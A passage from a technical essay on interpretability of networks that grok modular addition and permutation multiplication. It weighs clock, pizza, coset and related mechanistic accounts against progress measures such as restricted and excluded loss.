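$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\big(\cos(w_k(2a-c)) + \cos(w_k(2b-c))\big)$$

These are waves at twice the key frequency, in a alone or in b alone, so restriction deletes them. It deletes all the later terms too, because they multiply a wave in a by a wave of a different frequency in b. What remains is

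$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \approx 0.64\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Restriction therefore turns a pizza network into a clock network with logits 0.64 times the size. The right answer has the largest logit for every pair, including pairs nearly opposite on the circle, so a pizza network passes the test.

Restricting an ideal pizza network can never raise its loss over all pairs, and it lowers the loss if the extra factors, one for each frequency, vary. For a given a − b, the loss is a convex function of these factors, and restriction replaces each factor with its average. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average is never higher than the average loss.

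In the original study's main network, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss, and during training it raised accuracy. Nanda and colleagues attributed this to removing leftover memorization. They may well be right, but an ideal pizza network would show a similar improvement with no memorization to remove.

Excluded loss doesn't separate the two algorithms either. Deleting the key-frequency terms from a pizza network leaves the right answer's logit with $|\cos(\theta/2)| - 0.64$ at each frequency, which averages zero but is positive for about 56% of pairs and negative for the rest. By the same inequality, the loss over all pairs ends above 4.73, which is the loss from uniform guessing for P = 113 and exactly where an ideal clock would end.

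In practice the final level is a poor test, because any leftover noise in a clock network's logits also pushes the loss above 4.73. In four of the original study's main runs, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to 6.5 or more. As either algorithm replaces memorization, excluded loss rises and restricted loss falls. These curves therefore give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the clock and the pizza, unless we have an independent reason to expect the two to form on different schedules.

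### What the finished network shows

The logits themselves distinguish the two algorithms better. If we fit the clock formula to an ideal pizza's logits, the best coefficient is $2/\pi$. The average of the pizza's squared factor is 1/2, so the fit explains a share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 81\%$$

In an ideal pizza network, the clock formula explains the same share of the variance for any number of key frequencies and any weights on them. Another 18% of the variance lies in the waves at twice the key frequencies. In the original study's main network, the clock formula explained 95% of the variance, more than it can explain in an ideal pizza network.

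Zhong and colleagues measured something similar in Model A. After isolating one circle at a time, they found that the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula about 99%. They first standardized the logits and each formula's values. If they then compared them directly, without fitting a coefficient, an ideal pizza would score 80% on the clock formula, slightly more than Model A did.

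The original study contains two more pieces of evidence against the pizza algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found only 20 sizeable Fourier components in the main network's logits, all at its key frequencies. An ideal pizza algorithm would produce 20 more at the doubled frequencies, each about half as large. A single wave in a + b also made up 93% to 98% of the neurons' combined output along each key direction, whereas under the pizza algorithm it would again make up 81%.

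One complication is that pizza networks can partly repair their own weakness. Model A had three further circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each one takes waves at frequency 2k from the embedding and adds

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

to the logits, which helps most when a and b are opposite on the main circle. This is also the largest deleted term from the expansion above, with its sign reversed. An accompanying pizza of the right strength (0.42 times the main one) would cancel that term, and the clock formula would then explain 98.9% of the variance. So a share of 95% does not rule out every kind of pizza.

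It probably does for the main network, though. An accompanying pizza needs the doubled frequency in the embedding, and none of the five key frequencies is twice another modulo 113. The embedding has only one other noticeable frequency, so at most one key frequency could have such a partner. If one did, the share would rise to about 84%, assuming equal weights.

Some of the study's other networks are harder to classify, because the clock formula explained less of the variance in their logits. Any of them could be using the pizza algorithm, but noise or another algorithm could also have lowered the share.

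Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that use neither algorithm in a recognizable form. Only about 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the study's strict standard for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. We can't derive what restricted or excluded loss should do in such networks without knowing how they add.

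### Multiplying without attention

A network can produce the clock's logits without using attention to multiply. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a two-layer perceptron, a plain network with one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result:

$$\big(\cos(w_k a + \varphi_1) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi_2)\big)^2$$

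The square contains the product of the two waves, which the algorithm uses, and several unwanted terms. The neuron's output weights form another wave, with phase $\varphi_3$. If $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$ in every neuron and the phases are otherwise random, the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ from different neurons add up while the unwanted terms nearly cancel. With all frequencies present, the total is close to zero for every wrong answer.

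These logits follow the clock formula, with no factor that depends on a − b. In the limit of many neurons, the same averaging also gives this network the gradients of an ideal clock. Restricted loss, excluded loss, gradient symmetricity and the share of variance would not distinguish it from a network whose attention heads do the multiplying. Gromov's network would count as a version of the Fourier account if that account is stated broadly, with attention and neurons together forming the products, but not if it assigns each step to particular parts.

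Gromov found that ordinary gradient descent arrives at weights close to these, with $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ clustered around zero. Unlike the original transformer, this network grokked without weight decay, and the overall size of its weights began to grow at the onset of grokking, whereas the transformer's fell. Gromov also reports that periodic structure was absent while the network was overfitting and formed as it began to generalize. If so, excluded loss should rise late in this network, closer to the jump in test performance.

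*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies a similar network, except that a and b share the same input weights. Each neuron's two input phases are therefore equal, and the output phase is twice their common value. With squared outputs, the unwanted terms no longer all cancel. When every frequency is equally represented, the logit for an answer $j$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}[j = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\big([j = 2a] + [j = 2b]\big)$$

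where $p$ is the modulus and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 9 + 7, the right answer, 16, gets the tallest peak, but 18 and 14 get peaks half as high. At each frequency, the extra factor is the square of the pizza's, and the clock formula explains two-thirds of the variance. If ReLU replaces squaring and the phases are evenly spread, the pizza formula comes out exactly.

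| Ideal network | Extra factor, on average | Variance explained by clock formula | Variance at doubled frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Perceptron with separate random phases | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Pizza | 0.64 | 81% | 18% |
| Shared input weights, squared outputs | 0.50 | 67% | 33% |

The study also tested what the ReLU neurons contribute by training a network on all pairs modulo 23 and replacing ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly the level of guessing, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have no even part. The neurons must therefore supply the nonlinearity that combines a and b. Applying the same swap to a transformer would help show how much of the multiplication its attention has already done.

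Restricted loss is an especially weak test for perceptrons like these, because many of them use every frequency. Keeping the key frequencies then means keeping all of them, so even the idealized memorizing network has a low restricted loss. Excluded loss doesn't have this problem.

The study's grokking run also suggests a more capable memorizing network as a rival. Before the network learned to add, it learned that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. During memorization, it correctly answered unseen pairs (a, b) whose reverse (b, a) was in the training set, but failed on the other unseen pairs. With 75% of pairs in training, about three-quarters of the unseen pairs have their reverse in the training set.

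In the original setup, with 30% of pairs in training, a network that stored each training answer for both orders of the pair would cover 51% of the table. Under the same assumptions as before, with a logit of 18.5 on the stored answers, its restricted loss at five frequencies would be about 3.93 instead of 4.25. So memorization could account for more of an early drop in restricted loss, though excluded loss would still be near zero.

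### Remainders, and a method with no neurons

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that clocks, pizzas and perceptrons all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, remainders for several smaller moduli can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the sets have one number in common.

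With a prime modulus such as 113, no frequency divides the numbers into exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that each neuron instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency. Neurons at one frequency narrow the answer down to such a set, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer.

They prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a given relative margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For P = 113, their bound implies that with four random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of beating every wrong one by more than 0.4 (when each frequency contributes at most 1). This fits the original study, which found three to five frequencies in its main runs. They also report that perceptrons with one hidden layer use about half as many frequencies as the modulus,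 but adding layers or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful.

For the theorem, they model the logits as a sum of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the output formula of the Fourier account. The two accounts therefore predict the same restricted and excluded loss, and mostly describe one computation at different levels of detail. The remainder account also makes a prediction for moduli that aren't prime, where exact cosets are available. For modulus 66, McCracken and colleagues found that every architecture they tried tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, which a plain statement of the Fourier algorithm doesn't predict.

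*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) finds grokking on modular arithmetic in a method with no neurons or attention heads. The method fits a predictor, measures which input directions its outputs are most sensitive to, reweights the input accordingly, and fits again. It measures sensitivity with the average gradient outer product, which is the predictor's gradient times its own transpose, averaged over the training inputs. Over repeated rounds, the method learns features with the same periodic structure that neural networks learn.

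Like a network, this method scores every candidate answer, so we could compute restricted and excluded loss after each round. If the scores came to depend on a few frequencies, the loss curves would look much like a transformer's, although the method has none of a transformer's parts.

### Are the clock and the pizza one family?

McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as different implementations of one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing it differently. On this view, the two are still different circuits. A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that clock and pizza networks have equivalent internal representations, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

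They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs (a, b). The clock should produce a circle, with one point for each sum. The pizza should produce a filled disc, because the midpoints between points on a circle lie inside it. They found nearly identical discs in one clock model and one pizza model released by Zhong and colleagues, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance in each. The clock model's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza.

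Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the shapes by the neurons' phases. The inputs form a disc if every neuron has the same phase for a as for b, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the two phases are independent. They found the torus in perceptrons that receive the two embeddings side by side. Gromov's solution has the same arrangement, and its logits follow the clock formula. A network's logits can therefore follow that formula even when the clock's circle appears nowhere in its neurons' inputs.

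However, Zhong and colleagues measured differences in both gradients and logits in the same kinds of network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* also keeps the two algorithms separate, because the clock's logits lack the factor in a − b. If both sets of measurements are right, a standard transformer's neurons can receive pizza-like inputs while its logits depend much less on a − b. The neurons' biases, or connections that bypass the neurons, might remove some of that dependence.

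The claim that all these networks form one family is better supported for the first layer's inputs than for the whole computation, given the 95% share in the original transformer. The claim that clocks don't occur naturally would be more convincing if someone repeated the analysis on that transformer, whose neurons' combined output is much closer to a single wave in a + b than a pizza's would be.

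### Measures worth tracking

A network could also change from one algorithm to another during training. When a standard transformer has small random starting weights, its attention is nearly constant, as in Model A. It might therefore use the pizza algorithm at first and switch to the clock algorithm once its attention heads have learned to multiply. Restricted loss would fall throughout, so it would not reveal the switch. The waves at doubled frequencies would, because their share of the logits' variance would rise and then decline. The transform used for restricted loss already computes these waves, so tracking them would require almost no extra computation.

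Distance irrelevance would also be useful. In a memorizing network, whether the right answer has a high logit depends on which pairs were in the training set, not on a − b, so the measure is close to 1. It should fall as the network learns the pizza algorithm and stay fairly high if it learns the clock algorithm. Because memorization also gives a high value, we would need excluded loss as well to show that the network had stopped relying on stored answers.

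The closest existing work is the grokking run in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which tracked phase alignment, the concentration of each neuron on one frequency, and the size of the weights through memorization and two stages of generalization. But input and output phases are aligned in both that network and Gromov's, so phase alignment can't distinguish them. The gap between each neuron's phase for a and its phase for b could, because it is zero in the trained network and varies widely across neurons in Gromov's.

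| Rival explanation | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Measure that would separate it | Tracked during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Falls | Rises | Variance at doubled frequencies; distance irrelevance | Apparently not; Zhong and colleagues report the second for trained networks |
| Perceptron with separate phases | Falls | Rises, perhaps late | Gap between each neuron's two input phases | Apparently not; Gromov followed periodic structure |
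| Perceptron with shared input weights | Falls, but a weak test if all frequencies count as key | Rises | Extra peaks at 2a and 2b | Apparently not, though phase alignment has been |
| Approximate remainders | Same as Fourier account | Same as Fourier account | Preference for exact cosets when the modulus isn't prime | Apparently not; McCracken and colleagues report it for trained networks |
| Method without neurons | Falls if the scores use a few frequencies | Rises if the scores use a few frequencies | None needed, since we know what kind of model it is | Not applicable |
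| Memorization of both orders | Falls slightly | Stays low | Accuracy on unseen pairs with and without a mirror image in training | Yes, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* |
| Non-circular embeddings | Unknown | Unknown | How closely the embedding follows circles | Apparently not; Zhong and colleagues report it for trained networks |

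## What happened when a mechanism supported by progress measures was challenged?

Most alternatives to the Fourier account of modular addition came from studying networks built differently from the original. For the related task of multiplying permutations, three research teams examined the same kind of network and disagreed about how it works. The first team had applied restricted and excluded loss to its account, so the dispute is a good test of how much of a mechanism those measures can support.

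### Permutations, representations and cosets

A permutation of five cards specifies where the card in each position moves. There are 120 of them. The notation ab means doing b first and then a. The order matters. If a swaps positions 1 and 2 and b swaps positions 2 and 3, then ab moves the card in position 3 to position 1, but ba moves it to position 2.

The 120 permutations form a group, called S5. In a group, any two operations combine into a third, one operation changes nothing, and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo 113 is also a group. The network receives a and b as separate symbols and must output their product, ab.

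A representation $\rho$ assigns a square matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations at one frequency. For S5, they can be 5 × 5 matrices with a 1 in row i and column j if the card in position j moves to position i, and 0 elsewhere. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) counts the cards that stay in place.

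These tables all leave one direction unchanged (the one with five equal entries). Removing it gives the four-dimensional standard representation, whose trace is one less than the number of cards that stay put. This representation is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further. S5 has seven irreducible representations, and they play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. The simplest useful one is the sign representation, which is +1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

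A subgroup is a group inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave the card in position 5 where it is form a subgroup of S5. Following each of them with the same extra permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the card from position 5 to position 1. Doing the extra permutation first gives a different kind of coset, whose members all bring a particular card to position 5. Each kind divides the 120 permutations into five sets of 24.

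### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group, called group composition via representations:

1. Lookup tables turn a and b into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output map computes the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes c.

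The trace is largest when c equals ab, because $c^{-1}$ then undoes ab. With the standard representation, the trace equals the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and a wrong answer scores at most 2. With rotation matrices, the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case.

The main network had separate lookup tables for a and b, a layer of 128 neurons and no attention. It was trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, with the same weight decay as in the original study of modular addition. The finished network used the sign and standard representations, whose traces explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Its lookup tables consisted almost entirely of the 17 matrix entries in these two representations. Removing the part of the neurons' output that corresponds to $\rho(ab)$ in the standard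 representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for uniform guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence for step 2 than it appears, because they first discarded everything in the neurons' output that was not a combination of the entries of $\rho(ab)$. A change of basis then recovers the matrices from any network whose neurons supply all 16 entries, however the network computes them.

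### The progress measures for permutations

Chughtai and colleagues adapted the two measures to use the neurons instead of the logits. For restricted loss, they kept only the $\rho(ab)$ parts of the neurons' output, for the representations that the finished network uses. For excluded loss, they removed those parts and measured the loss on the training pairs.

The main run went through the same three phases as modular addition, over a longer period. The network memorized during the first 2,000 epochs. In the second phase, which lasted until about epoch 87,000, training and test loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose and the squared weights fell. Restricted loss began to fall by the end of this phase. Test loss dropped during the third phase, cleanup, which lasted until about epoch 120,000.

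The sign representation appeared in the logits around epoch 250, and the standard representation appeared around epoch 50,000. The sign representation can't solve the task alone because it only separates the 120 permutations into two halves. With another seed, test loss fell in two stages and plateaued between them while the network learned a five-dimensional representation.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, with four seeds each. They report only the final values of the measures for these networks. The table gives average losses for some of the networks without attention. D59 is the group of symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, and A5 is the group of even permutations in S5.

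| Group | Logit variance explained by the traces | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 93–98% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 |
| D59 | 49–57% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 |
| S5 | 39–85% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.7 |
| A5 | 44–51% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 |

The networks with the best restricted loss were those whose logits the formula fit worst. In one S5 network, the traces explained only 39% of the variance in the logits, yet restricting the network to the hypothesized parts brought its loss well below the test loss. The formula fit closely for modular addition, but restriction raised the loss. In one transformer trained on addition modulo 118, it rose from almost zero to 1.01. Chughtai and colleagues nevertheless concluded that all their networks implement the algorithm. They attributed the poor fit of the logits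 to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate multiplication and produce other terms in the process.

### Matching cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture and task and concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 (the permutations of six cards) and noticed that most neurons respond to cosets.

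For example, a neuron might help determine whether ab moves the card from position 5 to position 1. This depends on where permutation b moves that card and on the position from which permutation a moves a card to position 1. If the two positions are the same, the card ends up in position 1.

The neuron adds one number that depends on a to another that depends on b:

| Position | Number from a, if a brings the card there to position 1 | Number from b, if b moves the card from position 5 there |
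|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The numbers sum to zero in the 5 of 25 combinations where the positions match. Their sum is positive in 10 of the others, so the neuron fires, and negative in the remaining 10, so ReLU sets it to 0. If the neuron fires, the card didn't move from 5 to 1, but if it doesn't fire, the probability of that move rises only from 1/5 to 1/3. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires for the 10 negative combinations, so if neither neuron fires, the card has moved from 5 to 1. The output map uses neurons like these to lower the logits of answers they rule out. Knowing where every card went is enough to identify the permutation.

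To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how far a neuron's input $f$ from one permutation is constant within the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}(f \text{ within } gH)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

A neuron's score is 0 if the cosets completely determine its input. The search for each neuron's best match covered all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, most of them below 10⁻⁶. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more didn't change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

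This score is also a progress measure, derived from the rival mechanism. In the plotted run, the median score stayed near 1 and then fell rapidly as test loss approached its final value, so it gave little advance warning. For one neuron, which used a subgroup with six cosets, the score was 2.96 at step 100,000 and below 10⁻⁵ at step 130,000. The formula adds the variances within the six cosets without averaging them, so a score of 2.96 means that the average variance within a coset was about half the total. The cosets therefore already explained about half of the neuron's variation at step 100,000, compared with about 4% for arbitrary values, and the drop in the score looks more abrupt than the underlying change. Some early resemblance is likely, though, because the subgroup, like the key frequencies, was chosen from the finished network.

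### Interventions that could not tell the difference

Stander and colleagues tested the coset circuit by changing the trained networks, and the results matched all their predictions. If the circuit depends on two numbers cancelling, reversing the sign of both should not hurt performance, but reversing only one should ruin it. Noise that pushes the sum upwards should do more damage than noise that pushes it downwards, because it makes neurons fire when they should be silent.

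In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset circuit.

| Intervention | Accuracy and loss, S5 | Accuracy and loss, addition modulo 53 |
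|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99%, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55%, 0.071 |
| Swap the inputs from a and b | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100%, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69%, 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign for a only | 0%, 22.4 | 0%, 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88%, 0.029 | 49.8%, 1.79 |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98%, 0.0021 | 83.2%, 0.78 |

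Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. These tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks that work differently also pass.

Stander and colleagues had considered the improvement from replacing ReLU with the absolute value especially hard to explain by matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across neurons, so switching to |x| roughly doubles the logits. Doubling the right answer's lead would reduce a loss of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how many wrong answers are close behind, and the measured loss is in that range.

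### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues reviewed Chughtai and colleagues' four lines of evidence. They agreed that the logits correlate with the traces, but explained this by the number of cosets that ab and c share. They proved that for suitable subgroups, this count also correlates with the trace. They argued that the ablations fit both accounts. They found no evidence that the lookup tables store matrices or that the neurons multiply them, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. The weights do concentrate on particular representations, but Stander and colleagues considered this a by-product of the cosets.

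They also listed observations that they thought matrix multiplication could not explain:

- Nearly all neurons respond to cosets, which the algorithm does not predict.
- S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two descriptions can't correspond one to one. Circuits for one ten-member subgroup used either of two representations, depending on the run, while behaving identically.
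- Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons for different but related subgroups, which often share a representation, had a correlation of about 0.

The first is the strongest evidence. The third is weaker, because neurons computing different entries of the same matrix could also have uncorrelated output weights.

The coset account also has a gap. Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why the circuits concentrate on one representation, when a function that is constant on cosets usually involves several. The first study, by Chughtai and colleagues, already contained some evidence for cosets. They had plotted the lookup tables in two dimensions and seen clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-member subgroup, but they weren't sure whether the clusters meant anything.

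### A set of vectors that the matrices rearrange

Wu and colleagues argue that both accounts correctly describe individual neurons but don't explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the ReLU step. The coset account allows many sets of numbers that cancel in the right cases, including some that would make a network perform badly, and it gives little information about the output weights.

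Wu and colleagues' own account starts from a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card. They found that the vectors formed the corners of a tetrahedron in networks trained on the permutations of four cards, and the corners of an icosahedron in networks trained on A5. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set, and every pair has at least one neuron. All the neurons share one further vector, which determines the numbers they add and subtract.

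In the S5 example, this means that the circuit has 25 coset neurons, one for each possible move from a position j to a position i, and all of them use the same five numbers. Let $v(1),\dots,v(5)$ be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the table above. If each neuron lowers the logits of the candidates that make its move and raises the others slightly, the logit for a candidate c is

$$8 - \sum_{j=1}^{5}\max\bigl(0,\ v(a^{-1}(c(j))) - v(b(j))\bigr)$$

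where $b(j)$ is the position to which b moves the card in position j. (This worked example and the calculations based on it below are not from the papers.) When c is the right answer, every term in the sum is 0. For any other candidate, the five differences still add up to 0 but are not all 0, so at least one is positive and the logit is lower. The network gets the right answer without multiplying any matrices.

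The new account keeps most of both earlier ones. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has the form they describe if and only if it is both a combination of entries from one representation and constant on cosets. They mainly added a description of how the neurons relate to one another.

### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by trying to turn them into compact proofs, an approach they took from earlier work by Gross and colleagues. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. Their program takes the weights and a proposed explanation, then:

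1. builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly;
2. calculates the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealized network;
3. calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones;
4. counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation usually makes the guarantee useless because the idealized network is then too different from the real one. The method saves time because the logits in the idealized network depend only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so the lead is the same for every pair and checking one pair is enough.

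Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Using their account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run every pair of inputs. The coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%, and they report that they obtained no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

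On closer inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not follow the new account, because the shared vector varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the other 55 networks and 50.4% overall, so it was about zero for the 45 exceptions. All 100 networks used single representations and responded to cosets, so every network would have passed a test based on those two properties, including the ones Wu and colleagues say they don't understand.

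A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that their choices may have been too pessimistic. A tight guarantee is much better evidence, because it is hard to get one from an idealized network that differs much from the real one.

### What had the progress measures supported?

Restricted loss can't separate matrix multiplication from the coset circuit. Take the ideal circuit with 25 neurons. Restriction replaces each neuron's output with its average over all pairs that have the same product. For the neuron that tests the move from j to i, this average is 0 if ab makes the move and 2 if it doesn't. The restricted logits are then

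$$2 \times \bigl(\text{number of cards that } ab \text{ and } c \text{ send to the same place} - 1\bigr)$$

This is twice the trace from step 3 of the matrix algorithm. So restriction turns a coset network into one that multiplies matrices, just as it turns a pizza network into a clock network in modular addition.

Restriction also improves the coset network. The right answer scores 8 before and after. A candidate that differs from it by one swap scores between 0 and 6 in the full network, depending on the pair, but always 4 after restriction. This averaging lowers the loss, by the same convexity argument as for the pizza. The low restricted losses for S5 therefore don't require leftover memorization, and they are no reason to prefer matrix multiplication over the coset mechanism.

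Excluded loss would rise under either account, because deleting the $\rho(ab)$ parts removes the coset neurons' average contribution to the right answer. As far as anyone has shown, the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is close to 1 for both curves. The curves support the claim that the network gradually came to rely on certain representations of ab for its training answers, which later work has not overturned. They did not test step 2, which Stander and colleagues disputed.

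Other measurements on the finished network were more informative. Chughtai and colleagues had split the variance of the neurons that use the standard representation into parts that depend on a, on b and on ab, plus a remainder. The same split for an ideal coset neuron with the numbers above is strikingly close:

| Part of the neuron's output | Main network | Ideal coset neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
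| Depends on b alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Depends on ab alone | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The first two rows are weak evidence, since many ReLU neurons with balanced inputs would have similar values. But the remainder is about what a perfect coset neuron would produce, although Chughtai and colleagues suspected it was a side effect of imperfect multiplication.

The poor fit of the logits has a similar explanation. In the ideal circuit, the trace explains only about 53% of the variance, and no choice of five numbers raises this above about 57%. In the main network, the trace explains 79% of the variance that remains after we set aside the sign representation. This is a better fit than the ideal circuit's, so the main network is probably not a single ideal circuit either.

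### Could training have settled it?

Neither side derived a training curve that would have been unlikely if the other side's account were correct. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had finished grokking, apart from a few illustrations of neurons forming.

The accounts suggest different orders of development. If the representations are a by-product of cosets, a network shouldn't concentrate on one representation long before its neurons respond to cosets. The matrix multiplication account allows this because it doesn't require cosets. There may be such a gap in the published curves. The standard representation appeared in the logits around epoch 50,000 in one study, well before generalization, while the coset score in the other fell only as test loss did. But these are different runs, and the coset score makes the change look later than it is. A fairer comparison would track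 the share of variance explained by cosets and by representations in the same run.

Evidence about which solution training finds is already more useful. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 and expected the dimension of a representation to determine how often networks learned it. But networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have four dimensions. Wu and colleagues can explain the difference. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the first representation and 10 for the second, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the first needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100. They report that the sizes of these sets also match the order of frequency for the other representations. They already knew the frequencies, so this was not a prediction in the ordinary sense, but the sizes come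 from group theory and could not be adjusted to fit them.

### The reply open to Chughtai and colleagues

Chughtai and colleagues could answer that Stander and colleagues had discovered how step 2 works, not that it is absent. Whether ab moves a card from position 5 to position 1 is an entry in the 5 × 5 table for ab, so neurons that jointly detect such moves compute the entries of a representation of ab. Chughtai and colleagues had said that the neurons only had to handle a fixed set of matrices, not multiply arbitrary numbers, and had left open how they did so. The matrix account also covers groups such as addition modulo 113, which have no useful subgroups, and it identifies the single representations that the coset account couldn't explain.

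This is a reasonable defence of a broad version of the algorithm, in which step 2 means only that the neurons obtain $\rho(ab)$ somehow. But the broad version predicts less. It does not predict that neurons respond to cosets, that they share a vector or that one four-dimensional representation is more common than another. It is also weaker than the original paper's claim to have completely understood the algorithm.

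In 2026, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, which used S5 as a control task, still cited higher-dimensional representations and coset circuits as alternative descriptions of what successful networks build. *Sequential Group Composition*, from the same year, instead credited Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts.

### Newer work on training

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) tracks structure in transformers during training on S5 and several other groups, using each group's exact irreducible representations. It adds two controls that the earlier studies lacked. The researchers computed a null level from 200 untrained networks per task and required the signal to stay above it for six successive checkpoints. They also repeated the analysis with ordinary Fourier waves after numbering the group's members in 20 random orders, to test whether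 any set of waves would have done as well. As the title states, the structure shows up earlier in the basis that fits the task. The controls make this stronger evidence that representations matter during training, but it would not decide between the two accounts because coset neurons are made of entries from the same representations.

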